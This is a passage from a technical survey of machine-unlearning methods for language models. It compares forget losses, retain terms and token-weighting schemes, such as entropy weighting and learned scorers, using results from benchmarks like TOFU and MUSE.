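| Gradient ascent | 0.030 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −12.4 |
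| NPO | 0.175 | 0.076 | 0.529 | −10.0 |
| WGA | 0.471 | 0.005 | 0.644 | −16.3 |
| TNPO | 0.502 | 0.016 | 0.635 | −32.1 |

Per-token weights preserved far more than NPO's shared weight did and removed more of the forget set. But no method came near the threshold for forget quality, and TNPO scored the same as the original model. Wang and colleagues aim to erase as much of the targeted text as possible rather than match a retrained model, and they acknowledge that the scores for these two goals disagree here. The table does not show how well the models write when asked about the forgotten authors.

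### Limits on weights, entropy and margins

Researchers have since tried to limit other quantities than the target's probability. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, limit the model's weights. They prove that if gradient ascent drives the logits to infinity, either the weights of the last layer grow without limit or its gradients do at some steps. Their remedy builds on LoRA, which freezes the original weights $W_0$ and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to them. They pass each entry of the product through a bounded function $\phi$, either a hyperbolic tangent or a sine:

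$$W = W_0 + \phi(AB^{\top}).$$

No single weight can then change by more than 1. They apply the limit only in the feedforward layers, where they found the fastest growth. The forget loss is still gradient ascent, so its push on a token does not weaken once the token is improbable. The limit caps the total change in the weights but does not direct that change at names rather than phrasing.

On TOFU's 10% split with Phi-1.5, GradDiff with ordinary LoRA had a forget quality of about 10⁻¹⁵ and a utility of 0.28. The sine version had a forget quality of 0.943 and a utility of 0.52, the same utility as the retrained model. Over 1,000 steps, gradients grew to about 100,000 under ordinary LoRA but stayed between 10 and 100 with the sine. Garg and colleagues describe an improvement of several orders of magnitude in forget quality over earlier methods, but one baseline in their table nearly matches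 theirs. That baseline maximises the entropy of the model's predictions on the forget set, and it had a forget quality of 0.786 and a utility of 0.52.

BLADE, the method of Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, also raises entropy, but only up to a ceiling. With $H_t$ for the entropy at position $t$ of an $N$-token text and $V$ for the size of the vocabulary, its forget loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\bigl(0,\ \tau\log V - H_t\bigr).$$

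Once a position reaches the ceiling, its gradient is exactly zero, whereas NPO's only approaches zero. But the ceiling is the same for every position. With $\tau = 0.5$ and 128,000 tokens, it equals the entropy of a uniform choice among about 358 tokens. That might suit the start of a name, but a retrained model would be almost certain of many of the words around it. The loss also protects words the model predicts confidently less than gradient ascent does. In a two-token vocabulary, maximising entropy pushes a token with 99% probability more than four times as hard as gradient ascent.

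BLADE therefore protects the model in other ways. It trains only LoRA matrices, takes several quick steps to lower the retain loss before each forgetting step, and gives retention more weight whenever the retain loss exceeds a budget. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the 10% split, averaged over five seeds. Overlap is the ROUGE-L score between the model's replies and the stored answers.

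| Model | Utility | Probability of forgotten answers | Overlap with forgotten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.591 | 0.116 | 0.379 |
| GradDiff | 0.435 | 0.047 | 0.339 |
| NPO | 0.393 | 0.213 | 0.210 |
| PDU | 0.592 | 0.004 | 0.065 |
| BLADE | 0.593 | 0.009 | 0.039 |

BLADE preserved the model's utility but not the phrasing of forgotten answers. The retrained model still shares 38% of their wording because it writes in the same style. BLADE's replies share only 4%, which is probably less than a fluent answer with the wrong details would share. The researchers' combined score keeps rising as overlap falls, so it is higher for BLADE (0.803) than for the retrained model (0.677). The researchers had a language model grade the quality of replies, but only for questions about retained data.

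Their ablation on MUSE Books, which ran each variant once, is good evidence that the shape of the forget loss matters. The full method scored 0.658 on retained knowledge. Removing the ceiling lowered the score to 0.604, and replacing the entropy loss with gradient ascent lowered it to 0.060, even with all the protections still in place. With NPO's loss, the model kept its knowledge but also reproduced the books almost verbatim. Switching off the adaptive retain constraint reduced the score to 0.092, so a loss that stops pushing was not enough by itself.

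Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, point out that most forget losses specify only which tokens should become less likely, not what should replace them. Their method, MASC, compares the target with the $k$ most likely alternatives, a set $S$:

$$m = \beta z_t - \log\sum_{v\in S}\exp(\beta z_v).$$

The loss grows in proportion to this margin and becomes flat once the margin is low enough. Until then, it lowers the target's logit at a constant rate and raises the logits of the $k$ alternatives, so the lost probability tends to go to words that were already likely. The constant rate solves the problem that Eldan and Russinovich raised about "Ron", because the push no longer shrinks when the target is nearly certain. But that shrinking also protected nearly certain grammatical tokens, and this loss removes that protection.

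MASC measures the margin on 8 to 16 forget examples and stops training once the share of positions where it is still too high falls to a set tolerance or below. Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that when this condition holds, it limits the probability of reproducing an answer word for word, but the fact itself may remain. In the 22-word answer about Al-Kuwaiti, a model could meet a tolerance of 14% by suppressing the other 19 words and leaving the three-word name.

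On TOFU's 10% split with Llama-2-7B, MASC took 88 seconds, compared with 907 for GradDiff and 542 for SimNPO. Its utility was 0.666, higher than the original model's 0.628. Its overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.37, close to the retrained model's 0.40, so MASC probably kept more of the phrasing than BLADE did. However, the overlap varied considerably between runs.

### How retain terms hold phrasing in place

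A retain loss protects a structural token through the same shared weights that spread the damage. Suppose that "The" opens both a forget answer, where its probability is $p$, and a retain answer, where its probability is $s$. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity of the two hidden vectors, each of length 1, and suppose that only the output vectors change. Gradient ascent pushes "The" down by $1-p$ in the forget answer and by $c(1-p)$ in the retain answer. A retain loss of weight $\lambda$ pushes it up by $\lambda(1-s)$ in the retain answer and by $\lambda c(1-s)$ in the forget answer. This upward push is weak at first, because $s$ is near 1, and grows as damage appears. In the retain answer, the two pushes balance when

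$$\lambda(1-s) = c\,(1-p).$$

The net downward push on the forget answer is then $(1-p)(1-c^2)$. At a similarity of $c = 0.9$, this is 19% of the original push, so with the retain loss the model still loses phrasing, but much more slowly.

The retain answer also loses probability. As $p$ approaches zero, its probability $s$ settles at $1-c/\lambda$, where $c$ is the similarity and $\lambda$ is the retain weight. At a similarity of 0.9, $s$ settles at 10% for a retain weight of 1, 55% for a weight of 2 and 82% for a weight of 5. If a saturating loss has cut the forget push to a tenth, the same weights keep $s$ at 91%, 96% and 98%. A retain loss therefore works much better alongside a forget loss whose push fades.

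Experiments by Zhang and colleagues fit this account. They varied the retain weight from 0 to 5 while using NPO on TOFU's 10% split. Utility rose throughout, while forget quality rose up to a weight of 2 and then fell. They had not expected the retain loss to help forgetting, and they conjecture that it preserves answer templates and linguistic structure while NPO removes the facts. This is plausible, but the sweep doesn't test it because neither score measures templates separately. Larger forget sets needed higher retain weights. With weights of 5 and 12, NPO could forget 50% and 90% of TOFU, respectively, with a forget quality above 0.05 and a utility above 0.55.

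A KL term pulls every token's probability back towards its original value, not just the correct word's. Its usual form pushes each token's logit by the difference between its original and current probabilities, so the push stops when the two match. If the original model gave "the" 58% and "a" 30%, the KL term pulls both back to those values, whereas a retain loss keeps pushing towards whichever word the retain text contains. Wang and colleagues tested both with NPO and found that KL had the stronger protective G-effect.

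Either term acts only where retain text produces hidden vectors similar to those the forget loss targets. When $c$ is zero, neither term pushes the forget answer upward. Yin and colleagues found that only about 44% of the distinct word pairs in the forget set of TOFU's 10% split also occur in the retain set. Peleg and colleagues found that GradDiff damaged answers to harmless questions about "Challenger", which is consistent with this account because the retain questions never contained that word.

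Too much overlap between the retain and forget text is also a problem, because training on the retain text then reinforces what the forget loss is meant to remove. MUSE's forget and retain news articles both come from the BBC. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues measured a vocabulary similarity of 0.957 between them, against 0.391 for the two sets of book text, and suspect that this explains why their method did worse on news. MASC shows the same contrast, with its score for retained knowledge falling from 69.1 to 65.3 on books but from 54.9 to 23.1 on news.

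### Where GradDiff ends up

GradDiff combines a forget loss that never fades with a retain loss that counteracts it, so in principle it could settle at a balance or keep drifting. In July 2026, Yin and colleagues measured where GradDiff and 13 other methods ended up on TOFU's 10% split. They took the log-probability of the stored token minus that of the most likely alternative at the position in each answer where the model is least certain. They then averaged this margin over the forget set and compared it with a retrained model's.

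| Llama-3 model size | Margin after GradDiff | Margin of the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | −2.33 | −4.01 |
| 3 billion | −1.55 | −4.17 |
| 8 billion | −5.42 | −4.93 |

A margin of −4.01 means that the strongest rival is typically about 55 times as likely as the stored token. After GradDiff, the ratio for the smallest model was only about 10. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size, the margin stayed above the retrained model's, a pattern that Yin and colleagues call the margin cliff. The exception was GradDiff on the largest model, whose general utility had collapsed.

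Yin and colleagues explain the cliff as a balance between the two losses. They prove that the margin stays above the retrained model's if the retain term keeps the stored tokens' average log-odds above a certain floor. For saturating losses, they argue that the forget push fades until the retain term can offset it. GradDiff's push does not fade, so they assume the floor holds. The calculation with "The" gives a reason to doubt that assumption, because some downward push remains unless the two contexts are identical. GradDiff's margin may therefore reflect when training ended rather than a stable balance, and the result for the largest model looks like the same drift carried further.

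GradDiff had already reduced the smallest model's utility to 0.470, compared with 0.591 for the retrained model of that size in the experiments of Toufikuzzaman and colleagues. A model can thus lose general ability while the stored tokens at the least certain positions are still too likely, though these positions need not be the ones that carry the facts.

Yin and colleagues also argue against saturation, because a loss that stops pushing early can leave a fact easy to recover. After further training on 20 forgotten examples, the models' replies to other forgotten questions overlapped with the stored answers by 0.41 on average. The researchers then added a forget loss that keeps pushing until the margin falls to the retrained model's level, together with a KL term on general instructions. Overlap after the same further training fell to 0.18, but average utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11. The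 added loss covers every position in the answer, including the phrasing, so part of the drop in utility may come from pressure on words that did not need to be forgotten.

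## Choosing which tokens to unlearn

Saturating losses and retain terms limit the damage once a forget loss is already pushing on every word of an answer. Token selection tries to keep the push off words that need no forgetting. If $\ell_t$ is the forget loss at position $t$ of an answer with $n$ tokens, such as $\log p$ for gradient ascent, the weighted loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t\,\ell_t .$$

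The methods below differ mainly in how they set $w_t$. Some use only 0 and 1, which masks the tokens with weight 0 out of the loss, while others use graded weights. Several also change $\ell_t$, which makes it harder to tell how much token selection contributes.

### Labels from another model

In Targeted Information Forgetting (TIF), Zhou and colleagues use a second language model, GPT-4o, to label the words of the forget set. Given each question and answer, GPT-4o lists the words that directly answer the question. An author's name counts only if the question asks for it, and "father" and "mother" do not count if the question asks for the parents' occupations. The labels were fairly stable across three runs on TOFU's 1% split, with any two word lists sharing 87% to 91% of the words that appeared in either.

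Yüce and colleagues object that such labels are expensive for large collections and that someone must process the data that is meant to be forgotten. Labelling TOFU with GPT-4o takes only minutes, but it means sending the forget set to an outside company. One sample from the Harry Potter books in MUSE is about 175,000 words long, which exceeds GPT-4o's limit, so Zhou and colleagues label these books with DistilBERT, a small model that runs on their own server. They hide one word at a time, and if DistilBERT predicts it from the surrounding text, they treat it as general. This keeps the data in-house, but a word can be hard to predict just because the phrasing is unusual. If an answer says "predominantly" where DistilBERT predicts "mostly", the method labels "predominantly" as unwanted. On TOFU, GPT-4o's labels led to better forget quality than DistilBERT's.

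Giving a token zero weight in the unlearning loss removes the loss's direct effect on it, but updates for other tokens can still make the model worse at predicting it. When Zhou and colleagues applied NPO only to the labelled words, the model's loss on the other words in the same answers still rose, because the updates changed parameters that all the words share. They therefore add a preservation loss, which trains the model in the ordinary way on the general words in the forget answers. This loss acts in the same context as the damage, whereas a retain loss on other text helps only to the extent that the text resembles the forget answer.

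They also replace NPO's forget loss. Their version, the logit preference loss, compares the raw scores of the $m$ unwanted tokens before unlearning, $z^{\text{ref}}$, with their current scores, $z$:

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{t}\bigl(z_t^{\text{ref}}-z_t\bigr)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Together with the preservation loss, it forms Targeted Preference Optimization (TPO). The loss pushes equally on all the selected tokens, however confident the model is, and the push fades as their average score drops. With free logits, it would leave the other tokens' scores alone, so their ratios would not change. In the earlier example, "Leila" would end up with 72% rather than 97% when "Basil" had fallen to 1%. Near certainty no longer shields a token from this loss, but that matters little if the labels are right, because the loss covers only the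 unwanted words.

The results below are for Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 5% split, without a retain set. The original model's utility was 0.76.

| Forget loss | Utility, all tokens | Utility, labelled words only |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| SimNPO | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| TPO | not applicable | 0.67 |

With labels alone, gradient ascent preserved much of the model's utility, but its forget quality reached only 0.01. TPO had higher utility and a forget quality of 0.96. On Llama-3.2-3B, labels barely helped the three older losses, whose utility stayed at or below 0.06, while TPO kept 0.54. Most of the gain on that model therefore comes from the preservation loss and the new forget loss. On MUSE Books, with DistilBERT's labels and a retain loss, TPO scored 40.2 on retained knowledge, below the 52.7 scored by SimNPO, which uses no labels.

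Labelling also depends on the secret being in particular words. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for hazardous knowledge like that in WMDP, which is spread over many words. "Her mother taught her father to write" and "Her father taught her mother to write" contain the same common words but state opposite facts. A weighted loss can still act on such a sentence, since it lowers the probability of "mother" only in the context of the preceding text. But a labeller has no obvious word to choose, and the model needs all of these words elsewhere.

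### Comparing models trained on different data

A structural token is one that the model would produce without the forget data, so a direct test is to ask a model that never saw that data. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, train two assistant models, one on all the data and one on the retain set. Their method, Selective Unlearning, selects a token if the assistants disagree about it by more than a threshold $\gamma$:

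$$w_t = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \bigl|p_{\text{full}}(a_t) - p_{\text{retain}}(a_t)\bigr| > \gamma, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Both assistants should give a high probability to "The" at the start of an answer and be able to copy a name from the question. Only the assistant trained on everything should give a high probability to "Basil" after "1956 is".

The second assistant is a retrained model, so if it is as capable as the original model, the owner could deploy it and skip the unlearning. Wan and colleagues fine-tune assistants based on Mistral-7B. This takes little compute on TOFU because the invented authors appear only in a small fine-tuning set. For facts learned in pretraining, the same approach would require the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

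Their less resource-intensive alternative is a pair of n-gram models, which predict each token from counts of short sequences and take up about 20 megabytes. The version for TOFU uses three-token sequences, so it predicts each token from only the two before it and cannot account for a name that already appeared in the question.

To remove whole phrases, the method also unlearns the two tokens on either side of each selected token. In the answer about Al-Kuwaiti, this brings back "is" and the full stop. (The published pseudocode drops the later neighbours again unless they are themselves selected, so as written the window extends only backwards.)

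On MUSE News, the n-gram version scored 0.20 on retained knowledge, compared with 0.17 for GradDiff and 0.55 for the original model. NPO with a retain or KL term scored 0.25 to 0.30 but left more than half of the targeted knowledge in place. On TOFU's 10% split, the truth ratio on the retain set was 0.44 with n-gram assistants and 0.48 with Mistral assistants, compared with 0.39 for GradDiff and 0.48 for NPO with a retain loss. The improvement over GradDiff is consistent but small, and on TOFU neither version beat NPO, a uniform loss that saturates.

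### Nouns, confidence and entropy

Simpler selection rules need no second language model. FUNDIAL uses the grammatical analysis program spaCy to find either nouns or named entities, then applies its own distillation loss to them. Grammar is a poor guide to what the model learned from the forget data. In the 22-word answer about Al-Kuwaiti, the birthplace and date are also named entities, so an entity mask would select about ten words, although only three state the fact.

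Other rules rely on the probability $p$ that the model gives the stored token. SeUL, as Wan and colleagues describe it, unlearns only those parts of a text whose log-probability is below a threshold. A graded version, which the literature calls importance, sets the weight to $1-p$, on the assumption that facts are harder to predict than grammar. SatImp multiplies importance by the saturating weight of WGA:

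$$w_t = p^{\beta_1}(1-p)^{\beta_2}.$$

With exponents of 5 and 1, this weight is largest at a probability of 83% and falls towards zero on both sides. SatImp pushes down a name with 60% probability about 130 times as hard as an article such as "the" with 99%, compared with 40 times for gradient ascent and 3.3 times for WGA. However, a memorised name with 99% probability gets the same small weight as the article.

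In April 2026, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, proposed using the whole distribution rather than the probability of one token. Their method, Entropy-guided Token Weighting (ETW), computes the entropy $H_t$ of the model's prediction at each position and sets

$$w_t = \frac{n\,H_t}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}H_j}.$$

The weights add up to the length of the answer, so the method redistributes weight across tokens without changing the total. Training treats the weights as constants when it computes gradients. A temperature setting flattens or sharpens the distribution before the entropy calculation.

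Entropy can differ even when confidence, the probability of the stored token, is the same. If the stored token has a probability of 90% and a single rival has the other 10%, the entropy is 0.33 nats. If the other 10% is spread evenly over the rest of a 128,000-token vocabulary, the entropy is 1.50 nats. Koh and colleagues expect the distribution to be broad where a name could follow and narrow where grammar allows few tokens.

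One TOFU question is about the genre the Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim mostly wrote in. The table shows three of the rules applied to the stored answer. The last column follows the weights Koh and colleagues display.

| Part of the answer | TIF's instructions | Noun mask | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahraini author | Keep | Unlearn "author" | Low weight |
| Aysha Al-Hashim | Keep | Unlearn | Low weight |
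| predominantly wrote in the genre of | Keep | Unlearn "genre" | Low weight |
| Love Inspired | Unlearn | Unlearn | High weight |

The rules differ on whether to unlearn the author's name, which already appears in the question. Penalising the model for repeating the name in effect trains it not to copy from the prompt, which it needs to do in almost every conversation. Eldan and Russinovich raised the same objection about the sentence in which Harry introduces himself.

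Entropy gives the right answer here, but it is less reliable for thoroughly memorised facts. If the model gives a stored name 99% probability, the entropy at that position cannot exceed 0.17, however the remaining 1% is spread. Where either article is grammatical and the model gives "the" 58% and "a" 30%, the entropy is at least 0.93. ETW would then give the article at least five times as much weight as the name. Wu and Zhou also note that deeply memorised facts can have low entropy.

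The tokens that ETW emphasizes can differ even between similar answers. In another TOFU answer, about parents' professions, Koh and colleagues find that ETW highlights "Wait" and "Opt", the first tokens of "Waiter/Waitress" and "Optometrist". In an answer of the same kind, Yüce and colleagues find that ETW also puts weight on "respectable", "both" and "had". These words contain no secret information, but the writer could easily have chosen others.

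ETW's best result was suppressing the facts about as far as retraining did. On TOFU's 10% split with Llama-3.2-1B, the original model gave the fact-bearing tokens an average probability of 0.957 and the retrained model 0.415. ETW also reached 0.415, compared with 0.422 for WGA, 0.499 for SatImp, 0.539 for a noun mask and 0.647 for an entity mask. ETW's lead over WGA was clearer on the 5% split, where the retrained model's average was 0.384, ETW's 0.365 and WGA's 0.499.

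Only ETW and NPO passed the forget-quality threshold on the 10% split with the two smaller Llama models. On Llama-2-7B, NPO passed but ETW did not. Koh and colleagues chose each method's settings using the same scores they report, which probably makes all the methods look better than they would in use. On WMDP, the much cruder entity mask matched ETW's accuracy on hazardous biology and did slightly better on cybersecurity. All the methods in that test had been tuned to lose about ten points on MMLU.

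### Hiding the question's nouns

Wu and Zhou's method, TokenUnlearn, which appeared in May 2026, tests which answer tokens depend on the question. It hides all the nouns in the question and measures how far the log-probability of each stored token moves:

$$\Delta_t = \bigl|\log p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log p(a_t \mid \tilde q, a_{<t})\bigr|,$$

where $\tilde q$ is the question with its nouns masked. A large shift suggests that the token depends on knowledge about the subject. The method rescales $\Delta_t$ and the entropy to run from 0 to 1 within each answer, then combines them into a score:

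$$\phi_t = 0.7\,\bar\Delta_t + 0.3\,\bar H_t .$$

Wu and Zhou include entropy to identify facts that the model has learned only weakly, and rely on masking for facts it has memorised well.

The masking test could rank a copied name above the fact. In the answer about Aysha Al-Hashim, the model can write the name only because the question contains it, so hiding the name in the question should cause a large shift. By the time the model reaches "Love Inspired", the answer has already repeated the name, so hiding it in the question may change little. This problem does not arise in answers that state the fact without first repeating the subject.

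There are two ways to turn the scores into weights. Hard selection gives a weight of 1 to the top 20% of tokens in each answer and 0 to the rest. This fixed share suits some answers better than others. It allows about four words of the 22-word answer about Al-Kuwaiti, which is enough to cover the three-word name, but only about one of the six words in "The author's name is Hina Ameen," where the name has two.

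Soft weighting makes $w_t$ proportional to $\exp(\phi_t/0.5)$. Since the scores run from 0 to 1, the highest possible weight is only 7.4 times the lowest. If three tokens scored 1 and nineteen scored 0, the nineteen zero-scoring tokens would still receive 46% of the total weight.

Hard selection did better in most of the experiments. On TOFU's 10% split with Llama-2-7B, it raised gradient ascent's extraction strength on retained data from 0.42 to 0.63 and lowered it on the forget set from 0.16 to 0.07. Utility rose from 0.51 to 0.57, compared with 0.62 before unlearning. On Phi-1.5, a smaller model, selection raised gradient ascent's utility only from 0.33 to 0.35, far below the original 0.53.

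Wu and Zhou also measured the quality of written replies with MT-Bench after removing hazardous knowledge from Llama-2-7B. The original model scored 7.42. Gradient ascent scored 6.31 with all tokens and 6.76 with selected ones, so selection recovered about two-fifths of the drop. NPO scored 7.04 with all tokens and 7.15 with selected ones. In their ablation, selecting 10% of the tokens removed too little, while selecting 60% worsened both forgetting and retained answers. This agrees with the signal-to-noise argument that extra tokens mostly add noise.

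### Only the beginning of a fact

Zhai and colleagues narrow the selection further in PALU, released in January 2026. They start from labels like TIF's and unlearn only the first $N$ tokens of each sensitive span. They reason that a model that cannot begin a name will not finish it. In the answer about Al-Kuwaiti, PALU would suppress "Basil" and apply no loss to the later parts of the name. A KL term keeps predictions for the general words close to the original model's.

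On the chosen tokens, PALU does not use gradient ascent. It takes the $K$ tokens that the original model considered most likely, a set $S$, and draws their logits towards a common value $c$:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{v\in S}(z_v - c)^2 .$$

Once the logits of the candidates in the set are equal, the loss stops changing them. A low value of $c$ also shifts probability from the plausible candidates to the rest of the vocabulary, where most tokens would make no sense.

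Nothing trains the model to forget the later parts of the name, so anyone who supplies "Basil" may still get "Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" in return. Yoon and colleagues recovered names in a similar way, by supplying the opening of an answer whose template the model had lost.

Zhai and colleagues also report fluency scores from their gibberish classifier, which makes their comparison especially relevant here. These are results for Llama-2-7B on the 5% split:

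| Method | Forget quality | Utility | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.627 | 0.889 |
| GradDiff | 0.04 | 0.358 | 0.233 |
| NPO | 0.63 | 0.592 | 0.812 |
| SimNPO | 0.47 | 0.592 | 0.909 |
| TPO | 0.63 | 0.586 | 0.793 |
| PALU | 0.71 | 0.624 | 0.812 |

PALU has the highest utility and forget quality of the unlearning methods. It is as fluent as NPO, which weights all tokens in an answer equally, but less fluent than SimNPO. TPO, which also selects tokens, is slightly less fluent than PALU and NPO. All four are far more fluent than GradDiff, but the two that select tokens are no more fluent than NPO and SimNPO, whose uniform losses saturate.

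### Retain conflict

In June 2026, Yüce and colleagues defined a token as forget-specific if the model can suppress it and still predict the retained text as well as possible. This definition doesn't refer to grammar or confidence. Retain conflict is their term for the unavoidable harm that suppressing a token does to predictions of the retained text.

Let $R(\theta)$ be the loss on the retain set for a model with weights $\theta$, and $R^*$ the lowest value it can reach. Let $\ell_{\min}$ be the lowest possible forget loss on a token. For a set $A$ of token positions in the forget set, the retain conflict is

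$$\kappa(A) = \min_{\theta}\Bigl[R(\theta)-R^* + \sum_{t\in A}\bigl(\ell_t(\theta)-\ell_{\min}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first difference measures the damage to retained text, and the sum measures how much forgetting remains. The minimum is the best compromise between the two. For "Basil", the minimum should be close to zero, because a model trained only on other authors predicts the retained text well and gives that name a low probability. For "is", it should be larger, because many retained answers use the word in the same construction.

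Computing this cost for every token would require a separate optimisation each time. Yüce and colleagues avoid that by learning the weights and the model together. They minimise the retain loss plus the weighted forget loss, with the weights restricted to 0 and 1 and exactly $m$ tokens selected. Their recovery theorem states when this finds the right tokens. It assumes that the forget set divides into forget-specific tokens $F$ and structural tokens $S$ such that

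$$\kappa(F)\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa(\{t\})\ge\varepsilon+\delta \ \text{ for every } t\in S,$$

with $\delta$ greater than zero. In words, suppressing all the facts together must cost less than suppressing any one structural token.

The proof starts from the lowest total loss for a selection $A$ of $m$ tokens, which is $R^* + m\,\ell_{\min} + \kappa(A)$. The first two terms are the same for every selection of that size, so the best selection is the one with the least conflict, $\kappa(A)$. Adding tokens to a set never lowers its conflict, so a selection drawn entirely from $F$ has conflict at most $\varepsilon$, while one that includes any structural token has conflict at least $\varepsilon+\delta$. If $m$ is no larger than the number of forget-specific tokens, the best selection therefore contains no structural ones. If the two numbers are equal, it consists of exactly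 the forget-specific tokens. If $m$ is larger, the method has to select some structural tokens, so the guarantee depends on a good estimate of the number of forget-specific tokens.

The argument depends mainly on the separation assumption. Yüce and colleagues concede that natural language may satisfy it only approximately. A deeper problem is that the minimum is taken over all possible model weights. A large network could in principle stop writing "is" after one particular question about Al-Kuwaiti and keep it everywhere else. This would not affect the results on the retain set, which does not contain that question, so the conflict for "is" would also be close to zero. In practice, suppressing structural tokens in one context damages predictions in similar contexts because training changes them together. A minimum over all possible weights does not account for this effect.

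The theorem also applies only to forget losses that are bounded below, which rules out gradient ascent. Yüce and colleagues use the loss $p^{\beta}\log p$, which is WGA with the weight inside the loss. With $\beta = 7$, their setting for TOFU, this loss reaches its minimum at a probability of 87%. Their models forget far more than that minimum implies, so training probably treats $p^{\beta}$ as a constant, as in WGA. If so, the theorem describes a somewhat different objective from the one they used in training.

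### Learning the weights during unlearning

Their practical method is Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU). Instead of storing a separate weight for each token, it computes the weight from the model's hidden vector $h_t$ with a single learned vector $u$:

$$w_t = \sigma(u\cdot h_t).$$

The method proceeds in four steps:

1. Set $u$ to zero, so that every token has a weight of ½ and the loss is uniform.
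2. Train the model for several steps on the retain loss and the weighted forget loss, with the token weights held fixed.
3. Freeze the model and update $u$ to lower the forget loss plus two penalties. One penalty draws the average weight towards a chosen share $\rho$, and the other pushes each weight towards 0 or 1.
4. Return to step 2.

The forget loss at each position is $w_t\,p^{\beta w_t}\log p$. The weight also appears in the exponent, which softens the updates while the weights are still uncertain.

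The third step shows that retain conflict affects the scorer only indirectly, through the token probabilities. While the model is frozen, the retain loss does not depend on $u$. The scorer can lower the forget loss by raising the weight of tokens whose probability has begun to fall, until saturation removes the benefit. Raising the weight of tokens that the retain loss has kept at a probability near 100% barely lowers the forget loss, because $\log p$ is close to zero there.

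Two of the researchers' tests fit this reading. The scorer identified the facts when it was trained against a model trained only on the retain set, but not when it was trained against the original model, which is nearly certain of every word in the forget set. In ATWU, the partly unlearned model gradually takes the place of the retain-only model, so the method has something in common with the assistants of Wan and colleagues. This also means the scorer could learn to select shared phrasing if that phrasing collapses before the names do, as it did in the experiments of Yoon and colleagues.

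How often the scorer is updated has a large effect on the results. Yüce and colleagues use a net score, which is the forgetting score minus the percentage drop in the judge's rating of retained answers. In ablations with Llama-3.2-1B, run on an earlier version of their code, the net score was 67 when they updated the scorer every five model steps and 63 when they updated it every ten. It fell to 31 when they updated the scorer at every step and to 35 when they trained the scorer and model simultaneously. Without the penalty on the average weight, the net score stayed between 45 and 50.

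A scorer from a finished run also worked when the researchers froze it and reused it with a fresh model, reaching a net score of 72. A scorer trained beforehand on the original model reached only 26. In two examples about real people, the learned scorer gave high weights to "Michael Phelps" and "swimming" and to the names of the Obamas' dogs, so it apparently recognized more than the author names in TOFU.

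On TOFU's 10% split with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ATWU had the highest net score of the nine methods tested, 91.7, and a win rate of 58% against the original model. JensUn came second with 88.3 and RMU third with 85.9, though neither selects tokens and JensUn's output was highly repetitive. On the 1% split, where the scorer has only 40 answers to learn from, ATWU scored 50.0, below DPO's 70.6.

A harder test used RWKU, a benchmark of facts about real public figures. Its forget set contains paragraphs of prose, but the model is tested with questions. ATWU scored 58.7 and WGA scored 51.9. Adding the learned weights to NPO raised its net score from 8.5 to 18.9, but its win rate only from 33.5% to 35.5%. Better token selection improved NPO's forgetting but didn't repair most of the damage to the model's writing.

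### How well the rules find the facts

Yüce and colleagues compared the scores, treating Zhou and colleagues' GPT labels as correct. For each TOFU answer, they computed the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen forget-specific token scores higher than a randomly chosen structural one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The last two columns show how the corresponding methods performed when unlearning the 10% split from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Retained loss is the percentage drop in the judge's rating of retained answers.

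| Method | Basis of the weights | AUROC | Forgetting score | Retained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | Saturation | 33 | 50.0 | 8.5 |
| SeUL | Log-probability threshold | 54–63 | 42.6 | 6.9 |
| Selective Unlearning | Two language models | 54–63 | 31.3 | 4.1 |
| Selective Unlearning | Two n-gram models | 54–63 | 55.4 | 15.8 |
| FUNDIAL | Nouns | 67–68 | 40.9 | 5.6 |
| ETW | Entropy | 67–68 | 48.7 | 9.3 |
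| SatImp | Importance | 67–68 | 64.7 | 4.1 |
| ATWU | Learned scorer | 75 | 84.4 | 6.3 |

WGA's AUROC of 33 means that it usually gives structural tokens more weight than facts. Reversing its ranking would give an AUROC of 67, about the same as importance, because WGA's weight rises with the probability of the stored token and importance falls with it. Importance, entropy and nouns are nearly tied, so using the full distribution or a grammatical analysis was little better in this test than using that probability alone.

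Koh and colleagues found a more favourable result for entropy. In their test on the same split, ETW scored at least 6 points higher than every other rule, and importance scored 66. They used different human-readable labels, taken from the work that introduced SatImp, and the weights also depend on the temperature setting. A difference of a few points between two rules may therefore be due to the labels or the settings as much as to the rules.

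ATWU has the best score in the table, 75, and its results varied least from one answer to the next. It still ranks a structural token above a forget-specific one in about a quarter of all pairs. The hidden vectors contain enough information to do better. When Yüce and colleagues trained the same kind of linear scorer directly on the labels, it learned to separate the two kinds of token well in about a fifth of one pass through the data.

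Ranking tokens more accurately does not reliably improve unlearning. WGA has the worst AUROC in the table but forgets more than FUNDIAL and ETW, partly because the methods use different forget losses. The comparison also provides little evidence about fluency, because the original model's repetitiveness score was 559 and all eight unlearned models scored between 559 and 575. Even with the least accurate selection rule, replies to general requests were as varied as before.

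## Teaching a replacement answer instead of only suppressing the old one

Token selection limits which words a forget loss makes less likely, but it doesn't control where the lost probability goes, so it doesn't determine what the model writes in place of a suppressed name. Other methods train the model on a replacement, either a complete answer or a target probability for every token in the vocabulary.

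If the target gives token $j$ a probability of $q_j$, a training step towards it changes the logits by

$$z_j \leftarrow z_j + \eta\,(q_j - p_j).$$

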